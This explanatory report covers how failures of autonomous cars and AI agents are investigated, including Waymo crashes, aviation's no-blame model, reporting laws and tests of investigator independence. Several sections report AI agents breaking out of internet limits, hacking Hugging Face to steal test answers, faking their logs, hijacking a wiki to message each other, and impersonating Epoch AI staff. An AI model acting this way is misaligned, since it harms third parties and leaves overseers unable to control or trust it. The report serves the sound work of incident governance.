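# Independent investigation of failures in autonomous and AI systems

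## What a safety investigation is and what autonomy changes

In an independent investigation of an autonomous or AI system, people who neither built nor run the system establish why it caused harm or nearly did. Aviation has had international rules for such investigations since 1951. Some of the same investigators now also examine driverless cars. As of 2026, outside investigations of AI agents (programs in which a model carries out tasks on its own) mostly happen only if the company agrees. In all three fields, the organisation that built the system usually holds most of the evidence.

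A crash in California shows how many separate inquiries one event can set off. On the morning of 23 January 2026, a driverless car belonging to Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, gave the first facts in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). The Waymo car had just dropped off a passenger and was empty. The girl got out of the fifth car in a queue at a stop sign and quickly crossed the road between that car and a large SUV in front of it. The Waymo car, coming the other way at 17 mph, braked but struck her near its front right headlight. She had minor injuries. The speed limit there was 25 mph, but a 15-mph school zone had ended about 40 feet earlier on the car's route.

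Waymo is both the car's developer, the organisation that built the system, and its deployer, the organisation that runs it or offers it to users. Different organisations can hold these two roles. In Austin and Atlanta, Education Week (2026) reported, Waymo operates through a partnership with the ride-hailing company Uber. There may also be a certifier, an authority that approves or licenses a system and can withdraw its permission. Aircraft have a certifier, but in the United States and Britain no authority has to approve a general-purpose AI model before its release.

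### Four inquiries into one event

| Inquiry | What it is for | What it can end in |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's internal review | Finding and correcting the fault; deciding what to report | A software change, a recall, a public statement |
| Regulator's compliance or defect inquiry | Deciding whether a product or operator falls short of the law | A recall, a penalty, or closure without action |
| Police or civil case | Deciding whether someone broke the law or owes compensation | A citation, a prosecution, damages |
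| Safety investigation | Preventing a recurrence | A statement of probable cause, and recommendations that bind nobody |

Within days of the Santa Monica crash, Waymo published its account, *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026). Waymo put the speed at impact below 6 mph and estimated, using its own model, that a fully attentive human driver would have hit the girl at about 14 mph. That comparison covers only what happened after she came into view, so it doesn't show whether a careful driver would have been doing 17 mph past a line of cars outside a school at drop-off time.

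The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which oversees vehicle safety in the United States, took up that wider question on 28 January, when it opened an evaluation. *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) examines whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the school, the time of day and the children nearby. The evaluation covers the driving system in an estimated 3,067 vehicles and Waymo's response after the impact. NHTSA's inquiries can lead to recalls, which for software may require only an update.

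Santa Monica police investigated at the scene the same day. The Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school* reports that, according to preliminary police information, the girl had crossed outside a crosswalk and away from the crossing guard on duty. That information helps establish who broke a traffic rule, but it is much less relevant to how a driving system should treat children, who sometimes break traffic rules.

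The inquiries' accounts differed even on basic facts. NHTSA, which opened its file based on Waymo's report, described a child running out from behind a double-parked SUV. The NTSB, which had video from a school security camera and from the car, described a queue of cars waiting at a stop sign and said the girl had just left one of them. A driver might well expect a door to open in a queue like that outside a school, so the correction could affect the finding on caution.

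Companies seldom show how their internal reviews work. Waymo had to describe one in December 2025, when it filed NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) about cars that slowed or stopped for a school bus, then drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. Waymo dates the first known case, found through its field monitoring, to 22 September 2025. In October its engineers investigated a rise in such events, identified the behaviour and wrote a software change. On 30 October its Field Safety Committee decided to release the change ahead of the normal release schedule, and by 17 November every affected car had it. On 2 December its Safety Board decided to conduct a recall, after also considering how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. The review was quick, but Waymo chose the questions, held the evidence and judged the answer itself,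 and outsiders learned of the steps only because the law requires a filing.

### The model from aviation

The fourth kind of inquiry, the safety investigation, got its modern form from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations body for air transport. ICAO's rules for these investigations are in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation. The main principles were added slowly. The amendment table in ICAO's *Annex 13* (2024) shows a first edition in 1951, a stated objective for investigations in 1975, and a rule separating investigations from proceedings over blame only in 1994. The definition of an accident has covered unmanned aircraft since 2010.

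The only permitted aim is now prevention. ICAO's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13* describes investigations as not concerned "in any way" with apportioning blame or liability. The country where the accident happened normally investigates, and the countries of registry, operator, design and manufacture may each appoint a representative. Under the timetable in ICAO's fact sheet *Accident Investigation*, the investigating country sends ICAO a preliminary report within 30 days, which it may keep confidential, and publishes a final report within twelve months if possible. If the final report takes longer, the country must publish a progress statement on every anniversary of the accident. Final reports give findings, causes or contributing factors, and any safety recommendations, which are proposals for change addressed to a particular recipient.

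Annex 13 also separates the investigator from the regulator. ICAO's *Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2013), a set of proposed amendments, states that countries "shall establish" an investigation authority independent from their aviation authorities. Independence matters because the aviation authority approved the aircraft, licensed the crew and wrote the procedures, any of which may be part of the cause.

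The no-blame principle has a practical justification as well as a humane one. Engineers and companies that expect their evidence to end up in a lawsuit have good reason to share little of it. *Accident Investigators Are the Guardians of Public Safety*, an article in the journal Air and Space Law, credits the combination of no-blame and independence with giving investigators the chance to review crucial evidence. A no-blame inquiry leaves accountability to others. If it replaced the police, the courts and the regulator, an injured person would get only an explanation, so the model assumes that the other inquiries go on separately.

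A no-blame investigation can still address a company's conduct. After a test car under automated control struck a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, the NTSB examined the developer's safety culture, its oversight of the safety driver, and state and federal policy on testing, according to the board's list of *Automated Driving Systems Investigations*. The board can find that weak supervision contributed to a crash, but it does not decide who should pay or be punished.

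The model has gaps even in aviation. Countries may depart from Annex 13 if they notify ICAO. In March 2026 ICAO acknowledged that countries had ended some investigations early or transferred them to other organisations, so reports came late or not at all. Its Council approved new guidance on conflicts of interest and a clarification that investigators must have unrestricted access to all evidence without delay. Those changes apply from November 2028.

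### The NTSB as a working case

Congress created the NTSB inside the Department of Transportation in 1967 and separated it from the department in 1974, when it also authorised the board to evaluate other government agencies concerned with transport safety. The president nominates its five members and the Senate confirms them. According to NTSB's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026), the board investigates every civil aviation accident in the country, along with serious rail, marine and pipeline accidents and some others, but only "select" highway crashes. It therefore investigates a driverless-car crash only when it chooses to. With 416 employees in September 2025 and more than 1,300 new domestic events a year, it cannot pick many. By April 2026 its list of automated-driving investigations had four entries, two of them complete.

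The board can publish a probable cause, its formal statement of what caused the event, and make recommendations, but it cannot regulate or bring enforcement action. It has issued 15,682 recommendations to more than 2,500 recipients. Phil Koopman, who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, points out in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the board tracks and rates the replies, and that it has rated several of NHTSA's unacceptable. He still thinks the process is worth having, because the whole industry can learn something from a recommendation that would otherwise stay a company secret.

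Safety investigations are slow. Koopman estimates that a highway case takes up to 30 days to produce a preliminary report and 12 to 24 months to produce a final one. The Santa Monica preliminary report came out on 3 March 2026, 39 days after the crash. If that estimate holds, the final report will come out between early 2027 and early 2028.

A preliminary report gives facts but does not determine a cause, and readers often miss this. The NTSB's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a near miss (an event that could have caused harm but did not) in Austin on 12 January. An empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus and sent a prompt to remote assistance, a service in which a person elsewhere advises the vehicle, asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. The agent, in Michigan, answered "No",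 and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Two days after the report was published, the trade magazine School Bus Fleet (2026) wrote that investigators had reported "a remote assistance error" that allowed the car to pass. The NTSB had reported the wrong answer but had not yet determined the probable cause, and the agent's answer may turn out to be one factor among several.

### A modern statement of the principle

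Britain has written the no-blame principle into law for self-driving vehicles. Section 61 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* gives inspectors the main purpose of identifying, improving understanding of, and reducing the risks of harm from authorised automated vehicles on the roads. The next subsection adds that "It is no part of that purpose to establish blame or liability". The inspectors have statutory powers to gather evidence, but the recommendations they publish are not binding, and a separate regulatory function decides on sanctions. The wording is slightly looser than that of ICAO's Annex 13, which sets a "sole" objective rather than a "main" purpose, but the Act excludes blame just as plainly. The section was not yet in force in the September 2024 text of the Act.

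### Investigation, audit and monitoring

An investigation begins with a particular event and works backwards to its causes, though people sometimes use the word loosely for any outside look at a system. An audit before release tests a system against criteria chosen in advance, before it has failed in use. Monitoring means watching systems in service for signs of trouble. The causes an investigation examines may include the audit and the monitoring. In the school-bus case, Koopman asks how the behaviour got through Waymo's validation if it was new that autumn, and why the company had not dealt with it earlier if it was old.

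Safety investigations follow roughly the same order in every industry. Someone learns of the event and decides whether it merits an investigation. Someone then chooses an investigator and checks that person's ties to the developer. The investigator obtains the records, secures them against alteration and reconstructs the sequence of events. After that, the investigator looks for causes and then makes recommendations, which a certifier, developer or deployer may or may not act on.

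### What autonomy changes

After an ordinary crash, an investigator can ask the driver what they saw and why they acted as they did. In Santa Monica there was no driver to ask. In Austin there was a remote agent, who can explain the answer "No" but not why the software sent the question or acted on the reply while the stop arms were out. Engineers can describe how they designed the system, but that does not by itself explain why it moved off at that moment. Investigators may also attribute too much of the failure to the one human involved, because human error is easy to understand.

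The developer holds the evidence about the decision, which is in logs, software and test results. Outside cameras can show what the car did, but not what the software predicted or how it ranked its options. Austin's school buses carry cameras that film passing vehicles, and Koopman thinks this is the main reason most of the reports came from that city. Yet after the Austin school district had documented 19 violations, the head of NHTSA's defects office was still writing to Waymo to ask whether a fix existed. Autonomy can also help investigators, because a complete log is more reliable than a shaken driver's memory, provided that they can get the log and trust it.

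The system can also change during an inquiry. Waymo installed its school-bus fix across its entire fleet within 18 days of deciding on it, and by the time the company filed its recall, no car was running the faulty version. This speed is plainly good for public safety, but a car in the police yard may no longer contain the software that was driving it, and investigators can then examine that version only if someone kept a copy. A quick fix may also be incomplete. The Austin near miss happened eight weeks after the update had reached every car, and in November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the remedy had been adequate. Most of the violations had come after Waymo said the remedy was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

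Unlike a human driver's bad habits, a software defect can be present in every vehicle in a fleet. Waymo's filing reported that all 3,067 of its vehicles had the school-bus defect. The defect came from an interaction between two parts of the software. One was a long-standing feature to keep cars from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. It caused no harm of this kind until a release on 20 August 2025 changed the other part, which predicted the behaviour of other road users. The software then sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and the car moved. Someone who examined either part alone could easily have found nothing wrong with it.

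Because the whole fleet runs the same software, a single event is evidence about every vehicle in it. NHTSA opened its first school-bus inquiry, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), based on one media report from Atlanta. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, and the agency judged the likelihood of earlier similar events to be high. At that mileage, a fault that appears once in a million miles would appear about twice a week.

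Failures of learned models can also be hard to reproduce, which matters most for AI agents. A language model usually picks each word, or piece of a word, at random from a weighted list, so the same request can lead to different actions on different runs. Replay, which means running the system again on the recorded inputs, may therefore miss a real fault. If an agent takes a harmful action on one run in a hundred, twenty replays would all miss it about 82% of the time (0.99 to the power of 20), and it would take roughly 300 to reduce that chance to 5%. A developer's statement that it could not reproduce the event is weak evidence until the investigator knows how many times the developer tried, and with which version of the model.

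## Which events to investigate, and how investigators learn of them

Investigators cannot look into every failure, so someone must choose which ones to investigate. Britain's air, marine and rail investigation branches decide case by case, according to *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance* (Arnold and Perren, 2022), a framework written for the UK Department for Transport. When a branch receives a report, it assesses whether to go further and appoints a team only if it thinks an investigation is worthwhile.

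The harm an event did is the easiest thing to assess, and most reporting laws start from it. But harm depends partly on luck. The Waymo car that drove past a school bus in Austin hit nobody, but the same manoeuvre a few seconds earlier or later could have killed a child. Investigators can allow for luck by asking what would have happened if one or two circumstances had been different. They should not change more than that, because with enough changes any event becomes a catastrophe. It is tempting to go further with AI agents, because their failures are easy to extrapolate.

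Investigators usually learn little from a failure that others have already explained, unless it recurs after a fix. Recurrence means that either the explanation or the remedy was incomplete, a possibility NHTSA is now examining at Waymo. Investigators also need to know how many other vehicles or agents run the same software, since a small fault in a large fleet can do more damage than a serious fault in one machine. Even a fatal crash may not justify a full safety investigation if investigators could not learn anything from it, either because nobody kept the records or because the cause is obvious and unrelated to the automation.

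Arnold and Perren recommend a simpler rule for the early years, with an independent body investigating every collision that involves a vehicle at automation Level 3 or above, which drives itself in at least some conditions. As deployments grew, the body would put more effort into studying patterns across many events. The rule suits the small scheme they had in mind, in which driverless vehicles would travel at no more than 20 mph. For a fleet as large as Waymo's, it would probably overwhelm an agency with a staff the size of the NTSB's.

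### Near misses

The main argument for investigating near misses is that they come sooner and more often than injuries. If a fault injures someone once in every fifty times it appears, an investigator who waits for an injury will, on average, let 49 near misses pass first.

Other high-risk industries routinely collect near misses. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, found no widely adopted equivalent for AI. In September 2026 the research organisation GovAI recommended, in *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, that mandatory reporting cover near misses and that the law require independent investigations of the more serious ones. Near-miss reports would also serve the purpose of California's AI safety law, SB 53, which is to produce evidence for later policy, according to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026).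 If companies report only after someone is hurt, that evidence will arrive late.

However, someone has to read every extra report, and Sidhu and colleagues warn that automated monitoring of AI systems already produces large numbers of alerts for people to check. Near misses are also hard to count. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which tests models for the government, disclosed in 2026 that agents had exceeded their permitted limits in 10 of 122 test runs. It identified 19 cases, but most came from a single sustained line of activity by one agent, so a regulator could reasonably count 19 events, 10, or only a few.

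It is also uncertain whether minor failures in machines predict serious ones. Arnold and Perren cite research linking traffic violations to collisions among human drivers, but say nobody knows whether the link holds for automated vehicles. A company that searches carefully for near misses will also find more of them, so it may look worse than a careless competitor. GovAI therefore suggests trying out "safe harbor" arrangements, which would give some legal protection to companies that report early and candidly.

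### What companies must report

The word "incident" has no settled meaning in this field. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, includes events in which harm nearly happened, while the definition used by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, requires actual harm, so counts from the two sources are not comparable. Laws tend to define narrower terms. The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. California's SB 53 uses the term "critical safety incident", and New York's RAISE Act has adopted both the term and its definition.

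The table is current as of 5 December 2026. The deadlines for Article 73 and SB 53 come from Sidhu and colleagues, and New York's comes from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The last row describes NHTSA's Standing General Order, as amended in 2025, which requires companies to report certain crashes involving automation.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Does it apply now? | Must anyone outside the company investigate? |
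|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A serious incident involving a high-risk AI system | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | Not in practice | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | A serious incident involving a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" | "Without undue delay" | Yes | No, but the EU's AI Office may demand documents and access to the model |
| California, SB 53 | A critical safety incident involving a frontier model | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Yes | No |
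| New York, RAISE Act | As in California | 72 hours | From 1 January 2027 | No |
| NHTSA, Standing General Order | A crash soon after or during use of the automation, if serious enough | 5 days after the company learns of a more serious crash; monthly for lesser crashes of self-driving cars | Yes | No, but NHTSA may open an inquiry |

The European Commission published draft guidance on Article 73 in 2025, and its *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template* gave August 2026 as the article's starting date. EU lawmakers have since postponed the rules for high-risk systems. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, these rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in fields such as employment, education and biometrics, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into regulated products. Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, so it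 appears to have nothing to apply to until December 2027. Even then, it may not cover many AI agents. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) points out that an agent does not necessarily count as high-risk.

Article 55 is the duty that matters today for companies such as OpenAI, and the Commission has been able to enforce it through the AI Office since 2 August 2026. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) lists the office's powers, which include ordering corrective measures and imposing fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The office can use its powers to examine an incident closely but is not required to do so.

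In California the reports go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. The California Legislature's *SB 53* also requires the office to let members of the public report incidents, so an outsider could report something the developer has missed or kept quiet. The state can pass reports to other authorities, including the federal government. But the reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so an independent investigator may never learn that one exists.

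### When the company does not know

A company can report only what it knows about. NHTSA's reporting deadlines start when the company learns of a crash, so a carmaker that never hears of a crash has not missed a deadline.

Carmakers may not learn of crashes that they are required to report. A driverless-taxi company monitors its own fleet, but a carmaker may have no live connection to the cars it has sold. The NTSB (2026) listed "inadequate manufacturer awareness" of reportable crashes among the safety issues in its report of 31 March 2026 on two fatal crashes, in San Antonio and Philadelphia, in which Ford vehicles hit stationary vehicles. Both Fords were in a hands-free mode that steers and controls speed while the driver supervises, known as Level 2 automation.

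To address this, the board recommends (H-26-2) that NHTSA require new passenger vehicles capable of Level 2 automation to notify the manufacturer automatically of any crash that meets the order's reporting criteria. Separately, the board wants the vehicles to record more about what the automation was doing.

H-26-2 would close much of the gap, but slowly, because it covers only new vehicles. It would not help with near misses, and it may be hard to apply to gentle collisions with pedestrians, which are reportable but may barely jolt the car. NHTSA is also not required to adopt it. In the same report, the board rated the agency's action on a 2017 recommendation unacceptable and closed the recommendation, which had asked NHTSA to make manufacturers report crashes and the miles driven with automation on.

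AI developers have a similar problem. In July 2026, the Washington think tank CNAS warned that AI companies may lack the monitoring to notice when their own models do harm. Automated monitoring misses many incidents even in ordinary operations. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative-AI cloud services in which people rather than monitors reported 38.3% of incidents.

Outsiders sometimes find the evidence first. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, September 2026) describes traces that AI agents left on a public web-security service. The agents used the service to get around limits on their internet access, and tried three times to hack public data providers, including an Australian government website. The researchers linked at least some of the activity to agents that others had already attributed to OpenAI. The activity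 went back to at least 6 March, two months before the earliest incident then known. The researchers could find it only because the agents happened to use a service with public records.

### When the event falls outside the definition

In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on an internal cybersecurity test got onto the internet without permission. They then broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the test's answers. A senior official from the Office of Emergency Services said at a legislative hearing on 10 August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

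The law's wording makes that answer understandable. SB 53 covers theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and loss of control of a model, but only if these cause death or injury. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass. An event that has not yet hurt anyone is covered only if the model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it does not count.

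The break-in arguably came close to qualifying. The agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which looks like deception aimed at monitoring, and a cybersecurity test is not obviously an evaluation designed to elicit that. Whether the break-in qualified would then depend on whether the behaviour materially increased catastrophic risk. The developer makes that judgement first, and has little reason to say yes when it is unsure.

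A spokesperson for the office told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Any threshold has to exclude some incidents, but the company's own model carried out this attack, and a law meant to produce evidence about dangerous models would have been more useful if it had covered it. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, told the hearing it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. Because the reports are confidential, the public cannot easily tell whether a company has had no reportable incidents or is ignoring the law.

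OpenAI notified EU authorities of the break-in, according to GovAI. It also filed an EU report about a dormant German wiki that its agents had taken over to send one another messages. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reported that a Commission spokesperson confirmed that filing but would not say when it had arrived. The date matters because the takeover happened in the spring and Article 55 requires reporting without undue delay. The filings do not show that the Commission considers either event a "serious incident", since a cautious company might report an event that it thought did not qualify.

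Neither California nor the EU required an independent investigation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes one that went ahead because OpenAI agreed to it.

### Disclosure without a duty

Some organisations publish accounts of their failures without being legally required to. In September 2026 OpenAI introduced a voluntary framework, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, for disclosing cases in which its models behave in unintended ways, along with six reports from the previous six months. The framework is a useful source of events that reporting laws miss, but OpenAI decides what to disclose.

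Two smaller organisations went further in November. Trajectory Labs, a firm that tests AI models, had given agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents searched the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, for answers that did not exist. The commentator Neely (2026) writes in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* that they probed for hidden pages, attempted to attack the site's database and impersonated Epoch staff by name and job title. When Trajectory Labs redirected the agents to a local copy of the site, they worked out that it was a copy and twice went back to the real one. Epoch AI counts three events in October in *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* and says the agents accessed no private data.

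Trajectory Labs and Epoch AI published their accounts on the same day. Trajectory Labs described its own failures in detail, including a gap in oversight while a manager was on medical leave. Epoch AI proposed that firms that test models should, at a minimum, get informed consent before testing, monitor actively during the test, and report fully afterwards. The consent requirement would have made the biggest difference to Epoch AI, because its live website became part of someone else's experiment.

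Neely argues that each organisation was candid because it knew the other would publish, and that this did more to encourage candour than any statute. This is plausible, but it requires a second organisation with its own evidence and a reason to speak. When agents misbehave entirely within a developer's own systems, there may be nobody else to report it. Neely also concedes that two reports are limited evidence and that both organisations had reputational reasons to be open.

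### A triage procedure

An investigator who has just heard of an event could work through these steps, ideally within a day:

1. Ask the developer and deployer to keep the logs and the exact software version. This costs little, and delay may make it impossible.
2. Check which reporting deadlines apply. Whether an event is reportable and whether it deserves an investigation are separate questions.
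3. Write down the worst outcome that one or two changed circumstances could have produced.
4. Estimate how often the same failure could occur across every copy of the system.
5. Find out whether anyone has already explained the failure, and whether the surviving evidence could explain it.

The investigator should open a full investigation if a system's failure is unexplained and could plausibly kill someone or do comparable damage. If either point is unclear, a limited inquiry with a fixed end date makes more sense. All other failures go into a log so that investigators can look for patterns. The following three events are invented.

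A drunk driver runs into the back of a driverless taxi at a red light and dies. The taxi company must report the death to NHTSA within five days. Street cameras and the taxi's logs show that the taxi had been stopped for twenty seconds with its brake lights on. The police have a case to investigate, but there is no sign that the automation failed, so the safety investigator records the crash and closes the file.

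Another driverless taxi drives over a railway level crossing while the red lights are flashing, and a train passes 40 seconds later. The Standing General Order does not require a report because there was no crash, so the investigator hears of it from a passenger. The company runs 1,500 taxis, and each meets flashing crossing lights about twice a week. At 3,000 encounters a week, a fault that appears once in a thousand would send about three taxis a week across the tracks. Nobody has explained the failure, and it could kill everyone in the car. The investigator immediately opens a full investigation and asks the company to route its taxis away from level crossings in the meantime.

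An AI agent checking invoices for a wholesaler finds a supplier's password in an old email. It logs in to the supplier's server without permission, reads a delivery list and finishes its task. Nobody is hurt, and a report under SB 53 is probably not due. The developer says it ran the task twenty more times and could not reproduce the behaviour, but so few replays could easily miss a rare fault. The possible damage is unclear, because the next password the agent finds might give it access to something far more sensitive. The investigator opens a 30-day inquiry and asks the developer to search its other customers' logs for similar logins. If the search finds a second case, or if the agent tried to hide the first, the inquiry becomes a full investigation.

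## Who should investigate, and how to test their independence

Almost every candidate to investigate an event will claim to be independent, so it helps to ask more narrowly whether they could publish a conclusion that the subject strongly objects to and still keep their job, their funding and their access to evidence. The subject is the organisation whose conduct is in question, usually the developer or deployer but sometimes the certifier.

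An outsider can check most of the points below by reading a contract, a statute or a conflict-of-interest policy.

| Question | Passing answer | Failing answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the investigator, and who can dismiss them? | Someone outside the subject, who can dismiss only for stated reasons such as misconduct | The subject, or anyone who can end the work at will |
| Who pays? | Taxpayers, or donors with no stake in the result | The subject, in cash or in kind |
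| Who sets the scope? | The investigator, who can widen it as evidence comes in | The subject, which can rule out or drop a question |
| Who controls publication and redaction? | The investigator publishes; the subject may ask for cuts on listed grounds, and someone else settles disputes | The subject approves the text, or cuts what it likes |
| What past ties do the investigators have? | None that matter, or a published list, with conflicted people off the case | Undisclosed friendships, investments or former jobs |
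| What future ties could they have? | A ban on taking work from the subject for a fixed period | Investigators may negotiate jobs or contracts with the subject during the work |
| Can they work without the subject's tools and staff? | They take copies of the evidence and analyse it on their own machines | They see only what the subject's staff retrieve, on the subject's equipment |

Adding the answers into a score would mislead, because some failures of independence do more damage than others. If the subject controls publication, the public may never learn how well the investigator did on everything else. Using borrowed tools does less damage if the investigator can later repeat the analysis on a copy of the data.

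Independence is also separate from competence. A retired judge with no ties to the industry would pass most of the tests in the table but might be unable to follow an AI agent's activity log, which records its inputs, outputs, written reasoning and tool use.

Companies tend to use shorter tests. The AI developer Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. This test covers money and ties, and part of the last row, but leaves out who can end the arrangement and who decides what the public reads.

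### The organisation that built or ran the system

The developer will investigate a failure even if nobody else does, and for the first few days nobody can do it better, because its engineers can read the code, search the logs and ship a correction. Waymo shipped its school-bus fix in under three weeks, and an outside team might spend that long negotiating access.

But the developer fails almost every test in the table. This matters even if everyone is honest, because a manager who asks "what was wrong with the software?" will get an answer about the software, and may never ask why the company released that version or why nobody acted on earlier warnings.

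A deployer that investigates itself has the same problem. American forces used Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system from the software company Palantir, in the war that the United States and Israel began on Iran on 28 February 2026. Maven helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. The Pentagon is investigating its own strike and had not released any findings by 26 November.

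Meanwhile, the public has two partial accounts. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir replies that there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Both could be true. If old intelligence put the school on a target list, the software may have worked as designed while the people using it trusted it too much. Palantir's statement is hard to assess while the Pentagon withholds the evidence, because outsiders wouldn't have seen evidence of a fault even if it existed.

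Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude model at the time. According to The Next Web, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played. In this case the deployer holds the best evidence, and the company that built the model may know little more than what the press has reported.

The Pentagon has a good reason to restrict who sees the files, because targeting records can expose intelligence sources. That is a reason to use investigators with security clearances, but they need not answer to the department that carried out the strike. A congressional committee with cleared staff could read the same records.

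### A firm that the developer hires

A company under pressure often hires a law firm to investigate it. The firm can start at once, and employees have to cooperate because their employer is the client. But the company can ask for the report to be kept private, so the public usually sees these reports only when publishing them suits the company.

Cruise, General Motors' self-driving subsidiary, did publish one. In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her too and stopped. Then it tried to pull over with the woman underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise showed officials a video of the crash the next day, but California's Department of Motor Vehicles later said it had not seen the part with the dragging. On 24 October the department suspended Cruise's driverless permits.

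Cruise and General Motors hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine what Cruise had told the authorities. Cruise also hired Exponent, an engineering consultancy, to find the technical cause. Quinn Emanuel's lawyers interviewed 88 people and reviewed more than 200,000 documents, which is more than many public investigators could manage in three months. In their January 2024 report, they blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. Cruise staff had planned to show officials the video without describing what happened in it, but in some meetings a poor internet connection interrupted it, and nobody mentioned the dragging. Exponent found that the car had misread the collision as a side impact, and so had tried to pull over when it should have stayed where it was.

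The lawyers found that the evidence did not establish that Cruise's leaders or employees had set out to mislead regulators. This finding favoured their client on the question with the most legal risk. In September 2024, Cruise accepted a $1.5 million penalty from NHTSA for leaving the dragging out of its crash reports. In November, in an agreement with federal prosecutors, it admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

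The lawyers may have reached their view honestly on the evidence they had, and one case can't establish that hired firms go easy on their clients. But the finding is hard to reconcile with the later admission, and a reader in January 2024 had no way to tell whether a firm with a different client would have reached the same conclusion. Reports like this are most useful for their facts, which other investigators can check, and least useful for judging whether the client meant to do wrong.

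### A non-profit that works by agreement

Some AI companies voluntarily let in non-profit evaluators, a type of investigator that transport mostly lacks. The best known is METR, a Berkeley organisation that studies whether the developers of advanced AI agents are on track to lose control of them. It is funded mainly by donations, with a small contract from the European AI Office. It takes no money from AI companies or their employees, but it uses large amounts of free tokens (units of model use) from the companies. METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, carried out the voluntary investigation of OpenAI's agents after the Hugging Face break-in.

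METR's staff know what to look for, and companies have given them material that no regulator had. From August to October 2026, they examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

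METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the clearest recent example of what a company's control over publication does, although it assessed the company's progress rather than investigating an accident. Anthropic could redact any non-public information. The evaluators wrote that they could freely share their highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

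That reason is plausible. Details of how a leading company trains its models are valuable to competitors, and anyone worried about the pace of AI development has a reason not to spread them. But a reader can't tell whether a cut protects a training method or spares the company embarrassment. The agreement allowed METR to disclose that Anthropic had made cuts and whether METR's findings depended on them. METR also published a table of what it had seen but could not describe, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but still have to take METR's word for what the missing material implies.

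Anthropic let some awkward findings be published, although it had the power to suppress them. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version, in which the central estimate was just under two and the company thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought the company might already have crossed its own early warning threshold. None of this would have come out if METR had seen only the public version.

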